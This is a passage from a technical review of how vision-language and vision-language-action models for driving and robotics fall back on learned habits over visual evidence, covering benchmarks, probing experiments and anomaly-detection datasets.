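The same team looked more directly for the missing information in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small VLM. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the numbers inside the model. They did this at three stages of processing, then repeated the test with pictures of four or five plain rectangles.

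| Source of the answer | Animals: four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after the projection layer | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The VLM's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The VLM answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a classifier probe at the last layer could still distinguish most of them. This is the most striking evidence that a model encodes the information it needs and fails to use it, but the probe may have detected traces of editing instead of legs, because an image generator had made the five-legged animals by editing images of ordinary ones. A probe can also pick out information that the model never learned to turn into an answer.

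The rectangles make the second possibility more plausible. They have no canonical number and were drawn with code rather than an image generator, yet the VLM's own answers were only 15 points better than a coin toss. This model was therefore poor at reporting small counts even without a prior about the right number. With the animals, it also had a strong tendency to answer "four".

### Colour and size are easier to report

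For the blue-strawberry experiment, which required no counting, Golovanevsky and colleagues created a dataset called Visual CounterFact. They changed the colour of 575 objects, and in another 877 pictures they resized two objects so that, for example, a fly was bigger than a strawberry. They used objects photographed against white backgrounds. They tested three VLMs, LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters.

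On questions about "this" object, changing the colour lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.2 points, compared with an average drop of 42 points in CounterCount. The datasets and models differ, so the gap has no single explanation. But a colour change usually covers much of the object and requires no counting, and a white background gives few clues about what is normal. Models seem to answer from common knowledge mainly when the contrary evidence is a small detail in a familiar context.

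The researchers also tracked how the answer formed by converting the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When they showed LLaVA-Next an altered object and asked what colour most such objects are, the answer from common knowledge typically gained probability first, but the colour in the picture overtook it in the final layers. When they asked about "this" object, the colour in the picture was usually well ahead by the middle layers. For colour questions about most objects, the leading answer changed at least once across the layers in 58% of LLaVA-Next's cases but only 11% of Janus-Pro's.

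The researchers' steering signal moved most answers from common knowledge to the picture, but they tested it only on questions that the model had first answered wrongly. Steering in the opposite direction, from the picture to common knowledge, worked for 46% to 57% of colour answers and 28% to 52% of size answers. The signal also changed LLaVA-Next's attention to the image much more than rewording the question did. In these models, the two answers evidently compete inside the network, and outside intervention can change which one the model gives. Steering is not a ready remedy, because someone must first decide that the picture deserves more trust than common knowledge.

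### Newer models, more reasoning and image tools

Around September 2025, Vo and colleagues tested two newer models that reason before they answer. Grok-4 scored 17.7% on VLMBias, no better than the earlier models. GPT-5 scored 30.7%, but its improvement was uneven. It correctly answered 85% of the questions about altered chess positions but only 5% of those about animals with an extra leg.

Making a model bigger has not reliably helped either. In Vo and colleagues' tests, the larger versions of two open models gave the canonical answer more often than the smaller ones. In CounterCount's 2026 results, by contrast, larger models did better in every open family except Gemma-3. Even so, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the best open models, which are presumably smaller.

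Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge the pictures did little to help it detect altered details. Its accuracy on VLMBias rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used the tools on just 30% of the questions. It was right on 52% of those questions, but that figure may overstate the benefit, because o4-mini chose when to use the tools and may have used them where they were likely to work. On the animal questions, it was right only 8% of the time even when it used the tools.

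In tests published in July 2026 in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues removed that choice by giving the models a crop or an enlarged view of the altered area along with the question.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | Gain from the more helpful view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | +4.5 points (crop) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | +11.8 points (enlarged view) |
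| Six open models | 60.9% to 83.7% | 27.5% to 40.3% | −5.7 to +0.5 points |

The questions first reminded the model of what is normally true, so these scores measure performance when the prompt deliberately reinforces the model's expectations. People who knew where the change was also supplied the extra views. Even with that advantage, enlarging the picture lowered average accuracy on counting questions by 3.1 points, which suggests that a closer view helps only if the model can use the detail it shows.

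Training a model to locate objects before counting them worked much better than instructing it to do so. Molmo-72B can mark each object with a point, and when it did this in Vo and colleagues' 2025 tests, it counted the legs of 90% of the altered animals correctly. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model that always pointed, got 74% right. The five leading models averaged 2% on the same animals, and instructing them to locate each leg first raised that only to 2.8%. But the pointing models did poorly on other tasks, including the patterned grids.

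Neither CounterCount nor the tool tests measured how much a current leading model would gain from reasoning and image tools together. CounterCount's scores for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are newer than any of the tool tests, but the researchers had switched reasoning off.

### Artificial pictures and poor counting

A generated image of a five-legged dog may look strange in ways unrelated to its legs, and this could cause some of the models' errors. CounterCount partly addresses this concern, because the same generator made the factual images, and the models did well on those. But the counterfactual images went through an extra round of editing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a better control, in which the image model also regenerates the ordinary pictures without changing the answer, so that both kinds of image share the same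 visual style.

As another control, VLMBias drew its flags and game boards with code, which leaves no traces of an image generator in them. The five leading models still averaged only 9% accuracy on the flags and 2% on the boards, so such traces cannot be the whole explanation for the errors.

Image generators seem to have similar expectations. In the October 2026 experiment, only 36% of the pictures generated for counting questions were accepted, compared with 89% for colour. Some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or of poor quality. In VLMBias, though, a generator asked for a car with five rings in its Audi logo often drew the usual four.

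It is harder to rule out that the models simply count badly. The factual images cannot settle this, because a model that knows the normal number can get them right without counting. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* provides independent evidence of poor counting. It reports tests in which models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had to count three-dimensional blocks, a task with no normal number to rely on, and the best score was 20.5%.

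Alzahrani and colleagues reply that small numbers should be easy to count, and that a model with weak counting skills would spread its errors over different numbers. Accuracy on counterfactual images was indeed higher for small counts, at 69% when the correct answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. But 69% is far below the human score, and most errors across the dataset were the canonical answer.

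Errors that match the usual number show that common knowledge decided the answer, but not that it overrode a good reading of the picture. A model that cannot make out the count may reasonably fall back on the usual number. In the invented example of the five-legged animal, a reading that favoured five by only 2 to 1 would also produce the answer "four", and the error would then be due mostly to the weak reading.

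The blurring and attention experiments provide that missing evidence for some of the errors, since they improved the answers without adding information. They closed only 3 to 4 points of the 48-point gap between models and people. These interventions are crude, so the true share of errors in which prior knowledge overrode the image could be much larger. It is probably smaller than 77%, because o4-mini still counted badly after abandoning the canonical answer.

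Some features of real traffic could make these errors less likely than in the tests. A vehicle records an object in many frames and from changing angles, often with lidar as well as cameras. Its developer can also train the VLM on driving scenes, and an overturned trailer differs from normal much more than a sixth wheel does. But even a large hazard takes up little of the image at a distance, and small details were especially difficult in VLMBias. The five leading models were correct on 18% of altered shoe logos but only 0.4% of altered car logos, which fill less of the picture.

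The scores also don't predict how often a vehicle would make such an error, because atypical scenes are far more common in these datasets than on the road. If one scene in 1,000 were atypical, a model with CounterCount's average scores would be right 91.56% of the time, compared with 91.60% on ordinary scenes alone. A developer who tested it on everyday footage would be unlikely to notice the difference.

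## Driving and robot models that act on habit when the scene changes

Counting an animal's legs is very different from driving, so researchers have also asked VLMs about road scenes and tested models that plan a car's path or move a robot arm. One simple test is to remove the image and check whether the answers get worse.

### Driving questions with the picture blacked out

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about road scenes, and tested 12 VLMs on it. They showed the models clear images, images degraded in 15 different ways, such as by fog or a camera failure, and completely black images. The table gives the accuracy of seven models on multiple-choice questions about how a nearby road user was moving. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%.

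| Model | Clear picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

A model shown a black picture has only its prior to rely on, so the results for the clear pictures are more worrying. People answered 93.3% of the questions correctly from the clear pictures, while four of the models scored about the same with or without them. The pictures seem to have added little to those four models' answers, although answers to individual questions may have changed with little effect on the scores. The other three models lost 20 to 37 points without the pictures, so they had been using them. Two of those three fell below the guessing rate, perhaps because they sometimes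 declined to choose.

The questions revealed some of the answers because they named the camera and the object's position in its view. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" no matter what was wrong with the picture. An unbalanced dataset rewards this habit. In Xie and colleagues' original dataset, about 79% of the answers about the car's own next move were "going straight", so they resampled it to balance the answer options.

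In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. These models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and are not the ones used in commercial cars. When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, the models often still confidently recommended a driving action instead of replying that they could not see the road.

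To test the effect of weather, the researchers generated foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear daytime scenes. On average, the models changed their answers in 29% of cases, ranging from 13% for Moondream 2B to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. Some answers should stay the same, since fog does not change whether a junction has a traffic light, so these percentages don't measure how many answers were wrong. Moondream's other results are clearer evidence of a habit. It tended to answer yes, and it was right on 80% of the questions about night scenes, when a driver does need headlights, but on only 37% of those about clear days.

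The models also handled negation poorly. They usually gave the same answer when a question was paraphrased, but on negated questions about the weather scenes, five of the six scored between 37% and 52%, roughly chance. Qwen2.5-VL 7B reached 73%. A model that gives the same answer to "should the driver stop?" and "should the driver not stop?" is failing to process the wording of the question, which is a separate problem from overlooking what is in the scene.

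Whether a model needs the picture also depends on the question. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on images with added glare, fog, blur or lens obstructions. On questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points. Much of the knowledge those tests require can come from text. On questions about the objects in a scene, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30%, so that model had been using the picture. Its confidence did not fall to match, which would make it hard for a vehicle to detect the drop in reliability.

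### A driving model whose plans follow its own speed

A model might answer questions badly but still drive well, or the reverse, so closed-loop tests examine the driving itself. A simulated car carries out the model's plan, then the model receives the view from the car's new position and plans again.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, ran such tests on Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from NVIDIA. The model takes in four camera views and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In 24 scenes rebuilt from recorded drives, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the car's lane. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five, even though braking at 0.14 g or less would have stopped the car in time.

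An inserted vehicle may look artificial, so the researchers also used vehicles that were already driving ahead in the recordings. When the vehicle ahead kept going, the model never hit it. When the researchers made that vehicle stop, in 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the vehicle in 13.

In another simulator, the team built pairs of scenes that were identical except for an obstacle. A simple classifier could tell the two scenes apart almost perfectly using only the model's internal representation of the camera images, so the cameras had supplied usable evidence. Yet 58% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because a few obstacles were only 8 metres away.

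The plans depended mainly on the car's recent motion. On 120 recorded clips, removing the motion history changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blacking out the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 on another 120 clips that NVIDIA had flagged as unusual, such as drives through work zones. Steering depended much more on the cameras. The written reasoning, like the cameras, had little effect on speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

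Continuing at the current speed is a good prior for ordinary driving. Human drivers rarely get close to a stationary obstacle at speed, so recorded drives contain few examples where that prior is badly wrong. Tests on recorded drives can therefore easily miss a model that keeps its speed when it should slow down.

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the model could brake. Without retraining it, they gave the obstacle's exact location to the step that generates the path, and penalised paths that went too far. Collisions in the 24 scenes fell from 13 to none, so the model could brake. In the simulator with paired scenes, the correction worked almost as well using a location estimated from the model's own representation. The estimate did not transfer to the rebuilt recordings, where even after refitting it could not reliably distinguish a stopped vehicle from one moving ahead.

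These experiments make a stronger case for a prior-dominated failure than any of the crash investigations could, because the evidence was available, the error followed the usual pattern, and the model could have produced the right action. However, speed is also real evidence about where a car will be in a few seconds, so removing it takes away useful information as well as a habit. All the hazards were also simulated.

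Other driving models have similar faults. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes both with and without a stopped vehicle, although its text often mentioned the vehicle when there was one. VaVAM receives no direct information about the car's speed, yet it collided as often as Alpamayo on the same scenes. Leaving out the speed therefore doesn't fix the problem by itself, though the two models differ in many other ways.

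### How a robot can learn a habit by imitation

Developers usually train a robot's VLA by imitation. People guide the arm through each task many times, and the recordings pair each camera view and instruction with the movement that followed. In a simple version, training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity across all the recordings:

loss = average of |model's action − demonstrated action|

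The loss is low whenever the model produces the right movement, whatever the model based it on. Suppose that in every recording a soup can stands on the left of the same table, and the instruction is to put the soup in the basket. A model can reach a low loss by finding the can. It can do equally well by reaching left whenever the image shows that table, without identifying the can or using the instruction. It can also do equally well by reaching left whenever the instruction mentions soup.

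Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, express this condition as

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0

H is the uncertainty that remains about the task, T, once the model has the instruction, ℓ, or the scene, s. If H is close to zero in both cases, the model can identify the task from either input alone, and training never forces it to combine them. More recordings of the same arrangements do not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original recordings to all of them, success on rearranged scenes and new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the familiar ones.

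LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four main suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) contain ten tasks each. Most table layouts come with only one task, and the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model that has memorised its training can therefore score almost as well as one that understands the task.

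### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two groups altered LIBERO's scenes in 2025 to expose memorisation. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO could fall to 0%. When objects were moved in the Goal suite, for example, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5, a newer model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 38% of the time.

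The researchers also watched what the arm did when they told it to pick up a bottle of salad dressing but put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place. It grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. It also made almost the same movement as usual when the instruction was a string of random letters. These examples don't show how often such failures happen, and in some of the situations no movement would have been right. An arm that cannot find the bottle should stop or ask a human for help, but the demonstrations had not taught it to do either.

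*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors in robot tasks, including the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the layout. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera or the starting pose. π0's score fell from 94% to 16% with new camera views and to 7% with new starting poses. Unlike several of the VLMs in DriveBench, these robot models needed images, and their success rates fell to nearly zero when all the cameras went black.

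Instructions mattered less. OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, did about as well on the Object suite without an instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to target a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task.

Both benchmarks had faults in how they delivered instructions. Most instructions in LIBERO-Plus had the settings of the visual changes attached to them, and *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* describes a repair. Chen and colleagues corrected a similar fault in LIBERO-PRO. The early scores therefore may not reliably measure how well the models understood language.

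### Habit, unfamiliar views and neglected instructions

A model can fail a task for at least three reasons. It may act on a habit despite good evidence against it, be unable to interpret an unfamiliar view, or ignore the instruction. The table shows what we would expect from each cause alone.

| Test | Habit outweighs evidence | Unfamiliar views confuse the model | Model neglects the instruction |
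|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camera but keep the task | Succeeds, because the habit is still right | Fails | Succeeds |
| Swap two objects but keep the instruction | Reaches for the usual place | Mostly unaffected | May succeed by finding the scene's usual target |
| Keep the scene but change the instruction | Carries out a familiar task | Unaffected | Carries out the scene's usual task |

Most of the failures with new camera positions in *LIBERO-Plus* look like plain sensitivity to the view, because the task had not changed. The same seems true of many failures in *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate on average.

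A change of camera angle can also trigger the wrong habit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained a model on one group of tasks filmed from the left and another filmed from the right, then swapped the views. The model never completed the task it was given. Its "shortcut degree", which measures how far it carried out the tasks it had learned with that view, was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the swap had merely confused the model, it would not have carried out those tasks so often. The researchers deliberately linked view and task in the training data, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but not how common it is.

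OpenVLA-OFT succeeds even without instructions, which is the clearest sign that it neglects them. But in the LIBERO-MOR tests, adding competing text to the instruction cut its success to 0.4% of the normal level, so the text does influence its actions. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) kept each scene the same but gave π0.5 a new task, and success fell from 93.8% to 21.4%. When they changed only the destination, the arm failed in all 260 attempts. They concluded that the model largely ignores language, but success could also fall if the new instruction triggered the wrong habit.

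Chen, Hou and their team distinguished between these explanations by recording what the arm did in altered tasks. They labelled 381 attempts by π0.5. In 69%, the arm followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task and sometimes another from its training. In 27%, it followed the changed task at least approximately, and in 4% it moved without any clear pattern. On the Goal suite, a new instruction often set off a different trained task, which would not happen if the model were ignoring language.

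In nine trials, the researchers swapped the target with another object and also shifted the objects' positions. Each time, the arm adjusted its path to reach the object that had taken the target's usual place, not the one named in the instruction. The arm was therefore using the camera images to guide its movement rather than replaying a fixed one, but it chose the object by habit. These trials are the best evidence in the robot tests of a prior overriding what the cameras show, although the model might also have been poor at matching names to objects.

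The team also replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from another task, leaving the real scene and instruction unchanged. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. The experiment shows that the internal state influences which object the arm approaches. It does not isolate the effect of the prior, because the replacement also carried old visual information.

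### Higher scores in 2026

Models trained only on the original LIBERO tasks now do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reported an average of 79.5% in April, and in November *CogACT2* (2026) listed 89.0% for Qwen-RobotManip. Qwen-RobotManip scored 87% with new camera views and 76% with new starting poses, the two changes that the models of 2025 had failed on. Differences of a few points may mean little, since some teams may have used the instructions from before *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) repaired them.

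Progress on LIBERO-PRO is less even. The table combines results for π0.5 from *CogACT2* with results for two other models from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026).

| Model | Reworded instruction | Changed object appearance | Changed positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 85% | 28% | 25% |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 93% | 72% | 18% | 21% |
| X-VLA | 83% | 78% | 2% | 16% |

The models do well when only the wording or an object's appearance changes, since the familiar movement still works, but they do badly when a different movement is needed. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites an average of 85.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, so a model can be robust to most visual changes and still act on habit. LIBERO-Plus includes layout changes, but some of these only add distracting objects, and Chen, Hou and their team found that π0.5 could follow a target that had moved by 10 centimetres. Putting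 another object in the target's place is a much harder test of habit.

The training changes behind the higher scores fix different problems. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a model that receives a structured demonstration of the task along with its instruction. Its success rate was 23.5 points higher than a similar model's with new camera views but only 0.1 points higher with new layouts, because the demonstration showed the objects in their old places. VLANeXt, which averages 83.9%, uses the combination of components that did best on LIBERO-Plus out of many tried, so its score is partly the result of tuning to the test.

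Kim and colleagues trained their model, DILL, to predict how a task would continue in a form that stays the same when the view or background changes. DILL averaged 69.1% across four kinds of visual change in LIBERO-Plus. A model trained on the same altered images without this objective averaged 38.2%, so more varied images do not explain the gain. In the test with exchanged views, DILL's success rose from zero to 58% and its shortcut degree fell to 0.05.

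Other teams vary the relation between the scene and the right action. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a model with only 0.21 billion parameters, trained on varied layouts, surroundings and wording. The model receives the objects' positions as a separate input. It has the best LIBERO-PRO result of any VLA. It also keeps most of its success rate when the target moves up to 28 centimetres in one direction, whereas π0.5 almost always fails at that shift.

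Chen, Hou and their team mirrored or shifted the recorded scenes and adapted the movements to match, so that the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. They also trained the model on each original scene together with its altered version. In a controlled comparison, average success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%, while success on new tasks rose only from 21% to 28%. The added scenes changed the objects' positions, but some instructions still always named the same object. In the Spatial suite, the model kept picking up the bowl when the instruction named something else.

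Their first attempt shows that variety alone can make performance worse. For the Object suite, they mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the model could no longer rely on its habit and had no clear visual cue to use instead.

Training a model on new instructions for the same scene has worked only on a small scale. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success rate on one such task from about 4% to 90%. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, its success rate on the new tasks reached 28%. Adding the other 39 original tasks lowered that rate to 4%, because most of the training data again paired each scene with a single action.

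### Trials on physical robots

Physical robots show similar habits. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models on an SO-101 robot arm to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. π0.5 and another model, OTTER, were almost perfect at these tasks but failed when told to rotate the banana. A third model, w²VLA, which receives the object's location and the skill as separate inputs, could reliably apply a skill learned on one object to the other. The failures may reflect a habit of tying each skill to one object, or π0.5 and OTTER may never have learned the skills in a form they could transfer.

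Kim and colleagues repeated their exchanged-view test on a physical robot, linking each camera view to a target colour during training. After the exchange, an ordinary VLA followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and had a shortcut degree of 47.2%. DILL followed it in 80.2%, with no sign of the shortcut. A version of DILL that did not predict the future did about as well, at 83.3%, so separating the task from the view seems to have been enough to remove this habit.

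The trials by Chen, Hou and their team on a UR5e industrial arm come closest to testing the imitation explanation. Each model learned from 400 demonstrations. One model was trained on a single layout, and the others on four layouts in which the same instruction required different movements.

| Test on the physical arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
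| Familiar positions | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Reworded instructions | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Positions absent from training | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The number of demonstrations was the same, so the gain came from their variety and, to a lesser extent, from the paired training. A tester who tried only familiar positions and new wordings would have rated the single-layout model as highly as the others. Some of its failures at other positions may come from a lack of skill rather than from habit overriding evidence, because the arm had practised reaching in only one layout.

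## Datasets of unusual road objects and what they test

A robot arm trained in one layout can pass every test in that layout and fail elsewhere. Driving software faces a similar risk, because most recorded driving is routine. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, about 90% of manoeuvres are driving straight or regular turns, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore built separate datasets of unusual objects and scenes. Most of these test whether software notices an unfamiliar object, but the objects in the crashes and recalls described earlier were mostly familiar.

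### Staging, pasting, simulating and mining

The most direct method is to put objects on a road and drive towards them. For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues did this with pallets, balls and other items that might end up on a road. They filmed with two cameras mounted 21 centimetres apart, which lets software calculate distance, and labelled every tenth frame. Nine of the objects in the test recordings do not appear in the training recordings. The light and shadows are real, but someone has to choose and place every object. According to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), typical settings were housing areas, car parks and industrial areas.

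Pasting unusual objects into existing photographs is cheaper than photographing them on real roads. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) builds on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs. Its "Static" part adds objects cut out of an unrelated photo collection. The exact outline of each object is known in advance, but pasting can leave visual traces that reveal the object. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that methods trained on examples of outliers dominate the Static scores because of this artificiality.

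Simulation lets researchers place the object in the scene before the image is rendered. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced StreetHazards, which inserts 3D models from two libraries into streets from the CARLA driving simulator. Its 1,500 test images contain 250 different unusual objects, according to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). The objects fit the lighting better than cut-outs, but the whole street is artificial.

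Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA* mostly by mining, which means searching existing recordings for rare scenes. They started with a Chinese driving dataset of one million scenes. Their software grouped the lidar points above the ground into objects, then discarded those that one model classified as background, such as buildings or vegetation, and those that another model recognised as common road users. People checked the remaining scenes, about 10% of the total, and kept 1,057. The researchers added 443 scenes from two smaller datasets, using existing labels of uncommon objects instead of the automatic search.

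| Dataset | Method | Size | Sensors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Staging | 112 videos, 2,104 labelled frames, 37 obstacle types | Stereo camera, 2048 × 1024 pixels | Precise obstacle outlines, rough free road, a number for each object |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasting | About 1,000 images | Single camera | Anomalous pixels |
| StreetHazards | Simulation | 1,500 test images, 250 unusual objects | Simulated camera, 1280 × 720 pixels | Anomalous pixels |
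| CODA | Mining | 1,500 scenes, 5,937 objects | Camera and lidar | A box and one of 34 classes for each object |

### How the scores work

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a public competition with two sets of real photographs. The anomaly track has 100 web images showing objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The obstacle track has 327 images of objects on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The organisers keep the test labels private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

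Each method gives every pixel an anomaly score, and a threshold determines which pixels it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous, while recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the method flags. Average precision (AP) combines the two as the threshold loosens:

AP = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall × precision)

The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is just loose enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. The following invented example has 20 obstacle pixels and 10,000 road pixels.

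| Threshold | Obstacle pixels flagged | Road pixels flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Medium | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Loose | 19 | 76 | 95% | 20% |
| Very loose | 20 | 380 | 100% | 5% |

The AP is 0.5 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 77%. The FPR95 is 76 / 10,000, or 0.76%. Four out of five pixels flagged at that threshold are ordinary road, even though the false positive rate is so low. These numbers are plausible, since obstacles fill only 0.12% of the pixels in the obstacle track.

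### Rising scores and harder tests

Scores on both tracks have improved greatly. The last row of the table gives the best figure for each measure from the comparisons in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026). No single method achieved all four best figures.

| Result | Anomaly track: AP | Anomaly track: FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP | Obstacle track: FPR95 |
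|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, 2021 | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Best method, 2021 | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| Best figures by September 2026 | 96.6% | 2.0% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

Pixel scores favour large objects, because a cow close to the camera covers far more pixels than a distant box. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted separate anomalous regions. The best method of 2021 missed 85 of the 262 regions in the anomaly track and produced 413 false detections, even under the most lenient overlap rule they reported. On the obstacle images, a later method by Delić and colleagues scored 95.5% by pixel but still only 41.7% when it had to outline each object separately.

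High scores also transfer poorly to other images. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) describes ISSU, a larger set that labels familiar classes and anomalies in the same images. UNO, a method from 2024, has an AP of 96% on the older anomaly track, but in Delić and colleagues' tests it scored 56% on ISSU's still images and 37% on its image sequences after training on Cityscapes. Mu and colleagues had a similar gap on Fishyscapes, scoring 98% on the pasted objects but 78% on real photographs from Lost and Found. They attribute the gap to the small size of the real obstacles, so traces of pasting may not explain the whole difference.

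Newer datasets add three-dimensional data. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) labelled anomalies in lidar data alongside images from surrounding cameras. The set has 72 driving sequences and mixes objects encountered in traffic with staged ones such as chairs and surfboards, according to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A standard baseline that combines several models had an average precision (AP) of only 6.9% on the validation data. It scored an anomalous point higher than an ordinary one about 91% of the time, but that figure looks good only because it does not account for how rare anomalous points are. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) added 52 real scenes that include night, rain and snow, and found that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current 3D perception.

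### Datasets that score the car's path

End-to-end models and VLAs may not label objects, so developers test the driving path these models output. To build *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used rules and a multimodal language model to search Waymo's driving logs for 11 types of scene, including construction, debris and special vehicles. In a test on 6.4 million miles of driving, this search kept 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of that. The released dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long and filmed by eight cameras.

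For each scene, experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A model receives the rating of the path it matches best, with a deduction if the match is loose. The score never falls below 4, even if the model turns right when every rated path turns left. The best published method Xu and colleagues describe averaged 7.99. An average can hide rare but serious failures. A model that scores 8 in 95% of scenes and 4 in the other 5% averages 7.8, the same as one that scores 7.8 every time.

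KITScenes LongTail, by Wagner and colleagues, has 1,000 scenarios, including road closures, accidents and construction zones, each with six camera views. Its scale gives 10 for driving like the expert, 7 for driving at the wrong speed, 4 for ignoring the route instruction and 0 for crashing. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 had the highest average, 5.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.1.

This set also tests whether the path a model chooses matches the actions its written reasoning proposes. Only one model was fully consistent in more than half of the scenarios (50.3%). For eight of the ten models, carrying out the written actions instead of the chosen path raised the average score, so those models apparently understood more about the scene than their chosen paths showed. The two Alpamayo models' paths were better than their reasoning. Two smaller models often copied the car's past path as its future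 one, which could reflect either a strong expectation of continued motion or a lack of skill.

Xu and colleagues mention an older warning that extending the car's previous motion can score well on nuScenes without any camera images. A long-tail score is therefore more informative alongside the same model's score with its cameras blacked out.

Other recent sets recycle or extend existing material:

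- *UniUGP* (2025) turns Lost and Found, StreetHazards and Waymo's segments into questions for VLMs. Another VLM helped to write the answers, so some of its own expectations may have entered the answer key.
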